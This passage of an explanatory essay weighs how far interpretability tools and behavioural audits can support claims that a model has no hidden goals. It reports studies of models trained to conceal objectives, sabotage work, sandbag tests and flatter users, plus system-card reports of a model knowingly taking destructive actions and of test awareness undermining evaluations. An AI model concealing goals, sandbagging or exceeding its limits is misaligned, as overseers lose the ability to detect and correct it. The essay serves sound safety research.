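An unexplained remainder weakens claims of absence the most, and those are the claims that matter most for safety. For example, a developer would like to know before releasing a model that it has no hidden goal, but such a goal could account for very little of the model's activity. If it were active on one token in 100,000 and accounted for a tenth of the variance there, it would contribute about a millionth of the total variance. An SAE that explained 99.9% of the variance, far more than most SAEs for large models do, would still leave a remainder 1,000 times as large as the goal's contribution.

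Shrinking the remainder therefore does little to support the claim. If a dictionary explained 90% of the variance instead of 80%, the remainder would still have 100,000 times the variance needed to contain the goal. The goal also might not be in the remainder, because the dictionary might represent it with a latent whose description omits it, or with several latents that look harmless separately.

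Rare inputs cause a similar problem for behavioural tests. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in 100,000, a test of 10,000 random conversations has about a 10% chance of including an example. A 95% chance requires about 300,000 conversations. Both figures assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use.

Interpretability can help check whether a model's good score on a safety test depends on the model noticing the test. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, an essay on the work of Nanda's team, describes an experiment in which researchers subtracted a direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with noticing that it is being tested. The model's score on a test of misalignment rose from 0% to 8%, so the original 0% had depended partly on the model's awareness of the test. Subtracting random directions of the same length would show how much of the rise came from the disturbance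 itself.

Nobody can inspect everything in a model, so a claim that it lacks a mechanism has to rest on how often the search would have found the mechanism if it were there. Researchers can measure this by planting mechanisms and asking people who don't know what was planted to find them.

### Auditing games

In 2025, Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic tried this with a model they had trained to exploit flaws in reward models (the systems that grade a model's answers during training) and to conceal this objective. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that four teams investigated the model. Amodei, describing what appears to be the same exercise, wrote that several teams succeeded and that some made good use of interpretability tools.

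This result shows that people can find a concealed objective even with an incomplete explanation of the model. But it was only one objective, and the teams knew something was wrong. In a real audit, there may be nothing to find, so the auditors have to decide when to stop looking.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version of the test. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring a country, and then trained them not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model and could list up to ten suspected behaviours. When the agent could only hold ordinary conversations with the model, its list included the right one about 37% of the time. The best tools, which used another model to write many varied prompts, raised this to more than 50%.

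Tools that examine the inside of the model gave mixed results and helped mainly on the easier models. SAEs were among the less useful tools, but they made a large difference in one case. Some of the models quietly argued against regulating AI, and in one group the agent never discovered this through conversation. When the agent received a list of the latents most active on 50 general prompts, the list included several about AI regulation and oversight. The agent then asked the model about these subjects and found the behaviour.

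We can use these figures to estimate how much a search that finds nothing should lower the probability that a model has a hidden behaviour. Suppose that probability starts at 10%, and that the search finds such behaviours 37% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability falls only to 0.063/0.963, or 6.5%. A search that succeeded 95% of the time would reduce it to about 0.6%. Repeating the weaker search would not necessarily help, because it may find some behaviours almost every time and others never.

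A developer also needs to know how often the agents would wrongly flag a harmless model. The 37% success rate does not show this, because all 56 models had a hidden behaviour. The agents often had the evidence but failed to use it. They stopped using a helpful tool too soon or followed false leads, so a better dictionary would not have fixed every failure.

### Saboteurs and sandbaggers

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own audit on harmless models as well as saboteurs. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two ordinary ones. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts for the five models. A researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to judge them and classified all five correctly.

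The agent's own reports and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts showed the other two committing sabotage and writing that they intended to, but the agent's summaries of thousands of transcripts left this evidence out. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. This audit examined behaviour rather than activations, but it shared a weakness with explained variance, because an average can hide rare but decisive cases.

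Three successes out of three are encouraging but don't establish a high detection rate. A method that finds 37% of saboteurs would find three in a row about 5% of the time. Treutlein and colleagues also point out that their saboteurs made little effort to hide, and that a model that can recognise tests might behave well during an audit.

Auditors did much worse with models that concealed their abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. One team trained two models to sandbag and three harmless ones, and another team tried to tell them apart. The second team classified only one of the five correctly using conversation and probes for deception, and two when they could also train the models further. Random guessing would get two or three right on average. Five models are too few to estimate a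 detection rate precisely, but a developer relying on these methods would have had no good reason to declare a model free of sandbagging.

All these rates apply to planted mechanisms, which may be easier or harder to find than ones that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models were much easier to audit when they learned a planted behaviour from invented documents than when they learned it from example conversations.

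### What developers report

Anthropic has used internal evidence in several of its system cards, the documents in which AI companies describe their tests of new models. For Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected organisations in April 2026, the company trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the network, using a snapshot of the model from the later stages of training. *White-Box Interpretability*, an independent summary of the card, lists latents for "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". The SAE could reveal these concepts where they appeared at that layer, but it would not cover computations elsewhere in the network or anything the model learned after the snapshot.

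In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware these actions were wrong as it took them. This is a claim that something is present in the model's activity, so a large unexplained remainder does not count against it, but it does depend on the researchers having labelled that activity correctly.

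Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, by contrast, makes a claim of absence, that the model had "no new concerning alignment properties". The strength of this claim depends on how likely the tests were to reveal such properties. The experiment with the three saboteurs is evidence about this, at least for models that don't hide what they are doing.

Anthropic had judged the risk from misalignment in Fable 5 to be "very low". In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised that assessment to "low", explaining that incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations had made it more uncertain.

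OpenAI has relied more on reading what its models write while they reason. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes monitoring everything the model does inside the company, including its written reasoning. In the system card, OpenAI called the model's own alignment the main protection and monitoring an additional layer. It also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra's awareness of being tested limited what its evaluations could show. OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it", as quoted by the news site Transformer.

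That admission is more useful than a statement that OpenAI had found no sandbagging, because it shows that the search had little power and that finding nothing would therefore be weak evidence.

### How much to expect from interpretability

Amodei hopes for something like a brain scan for AI, a check-up with a high probability of finding problems such as deception or a desire for power. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and Amodei was willing to bet that it would dependably diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years. The main argument for trying is that behaviour is poor evidence about deception, and Amodei compared asking a model whether it is deceptive to asking someone whether they are a terrorist.

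This goal does not require a complete explanation. A model check-up that found 90% of planted problems would be valuable even if the SAE behind it left a fifth of the variance unexplained. But it would have to be shown to work on planted problems, and in *AuditBench* the internal tools were still far from that standard. Even if a check-up found most problems, we would not know whether the ones it missed were the most carefully hidden.

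After negative results of their own and similar ones from other groups, Smith and colleagues, including Nanda, reduced their work on SAEs and wrote that the field had probably invested too much in them. They doubt that current SAEs find a model's true concepts, or even that such concepts exist, but think an imperfect understanding may still be enough to tell whether a model is only pretending to be aligned. They want researchers to test interpretability tools against good alternatives on practical tasks and use whichever works.

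On this view, interpretability is one imperfect source of evidence among several. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly agrees but points out that researchers have to use substitute tasks because they can't test directly for the dangers they worry about. A tool's scores on those tasks may keep improving after they have stopped being evidence about the dangers. Tests that use planted goals have the same weakness if real goals turn out to be different.

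Some critics reject the search for mechanisms altogether. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) compares a language model to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. The essay argues that compressing a model of several terabytes into an explanation short enough for a person to understand loses the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. As an example of the field's poor record, it cites a project in which DeepMind researchers spent months tracing a single skill in a model with 70 billion parameters, but their explanation worked less well when the format of the questions changed slightly.

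The argument about unusual cases is a good reason to distrust claims of completeness and absence. It is weaker against the other claims, which don't require understanding the whole model. A researcher can show that a particular direction affects a model's answers without explaining the rest of the network.

The essay recommends working from the top down instead, by finding and adjusting directions for broad properties such as honesty. DeepMind's linear probe worked well, which supports this approach for detecting a known problem. But someone has to choose the property and provide examples before training a probe, so the approach is not well suited to finding a goal that nobody has thought of. For the models that opposed AI regulation, a list of latents suggested where to look, which a probe for honesty might not have done.

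The evidence so far fits Nanda's position best. Internal methods have revealed things that talking to the model did not, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they are useless. But they have also missed a great deal, and simpler methods have often matched or beaten them. Amodei's goal may still be achievable, but nobody has yet shown a search powerful enough to support a general claim that a model has no hidden problems.

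### What to state beside a claim

A reader can judge a claim based on a partial explanation only if the researcher also reports:

1. How much is unexplained, by which measure, and what the measure divides by. "80% explained" could refer to variance, loss recovered or influence in a diagram.
2. Which inputs the researcher tested, how many there were and how they were chosen, including their languages and subjects.
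3. The same figures for the inputs that matter for safety, since the average over ordinary text can conceal a much larger remainder on, say, disguised requests for malware.
4. What happens to the behaviour in question when the remainder is removed, compared with an equally large random change.
5. How many planted mechanisms the same search found, how many it missed, and how often it reported one in a model that had none.

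The fourth item matters less for a monitor that reads the whole activation, and the fifth is essential for claiming that something is absent. Suppose a developer reports finding no hidden loyalty to any country in its model. The SAE it used left 20% of the variance unexplained on ordinary text and 35% on 5,000 conversations about politics, and removing the remainder changed the model's answer in 12% of those conversations. The same search found 14 of 20 planted loyalties and wrongly reported a loyalty in 2 of 20 clean models.

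Given these invented figures, a reader who had thought there was a 10% chance of a hidden loyalty should lower that estimate to (0.1 × 0.3)/(0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9), or about 3.6%, provided that a real loyalty would be as easy to find as the planted ones.
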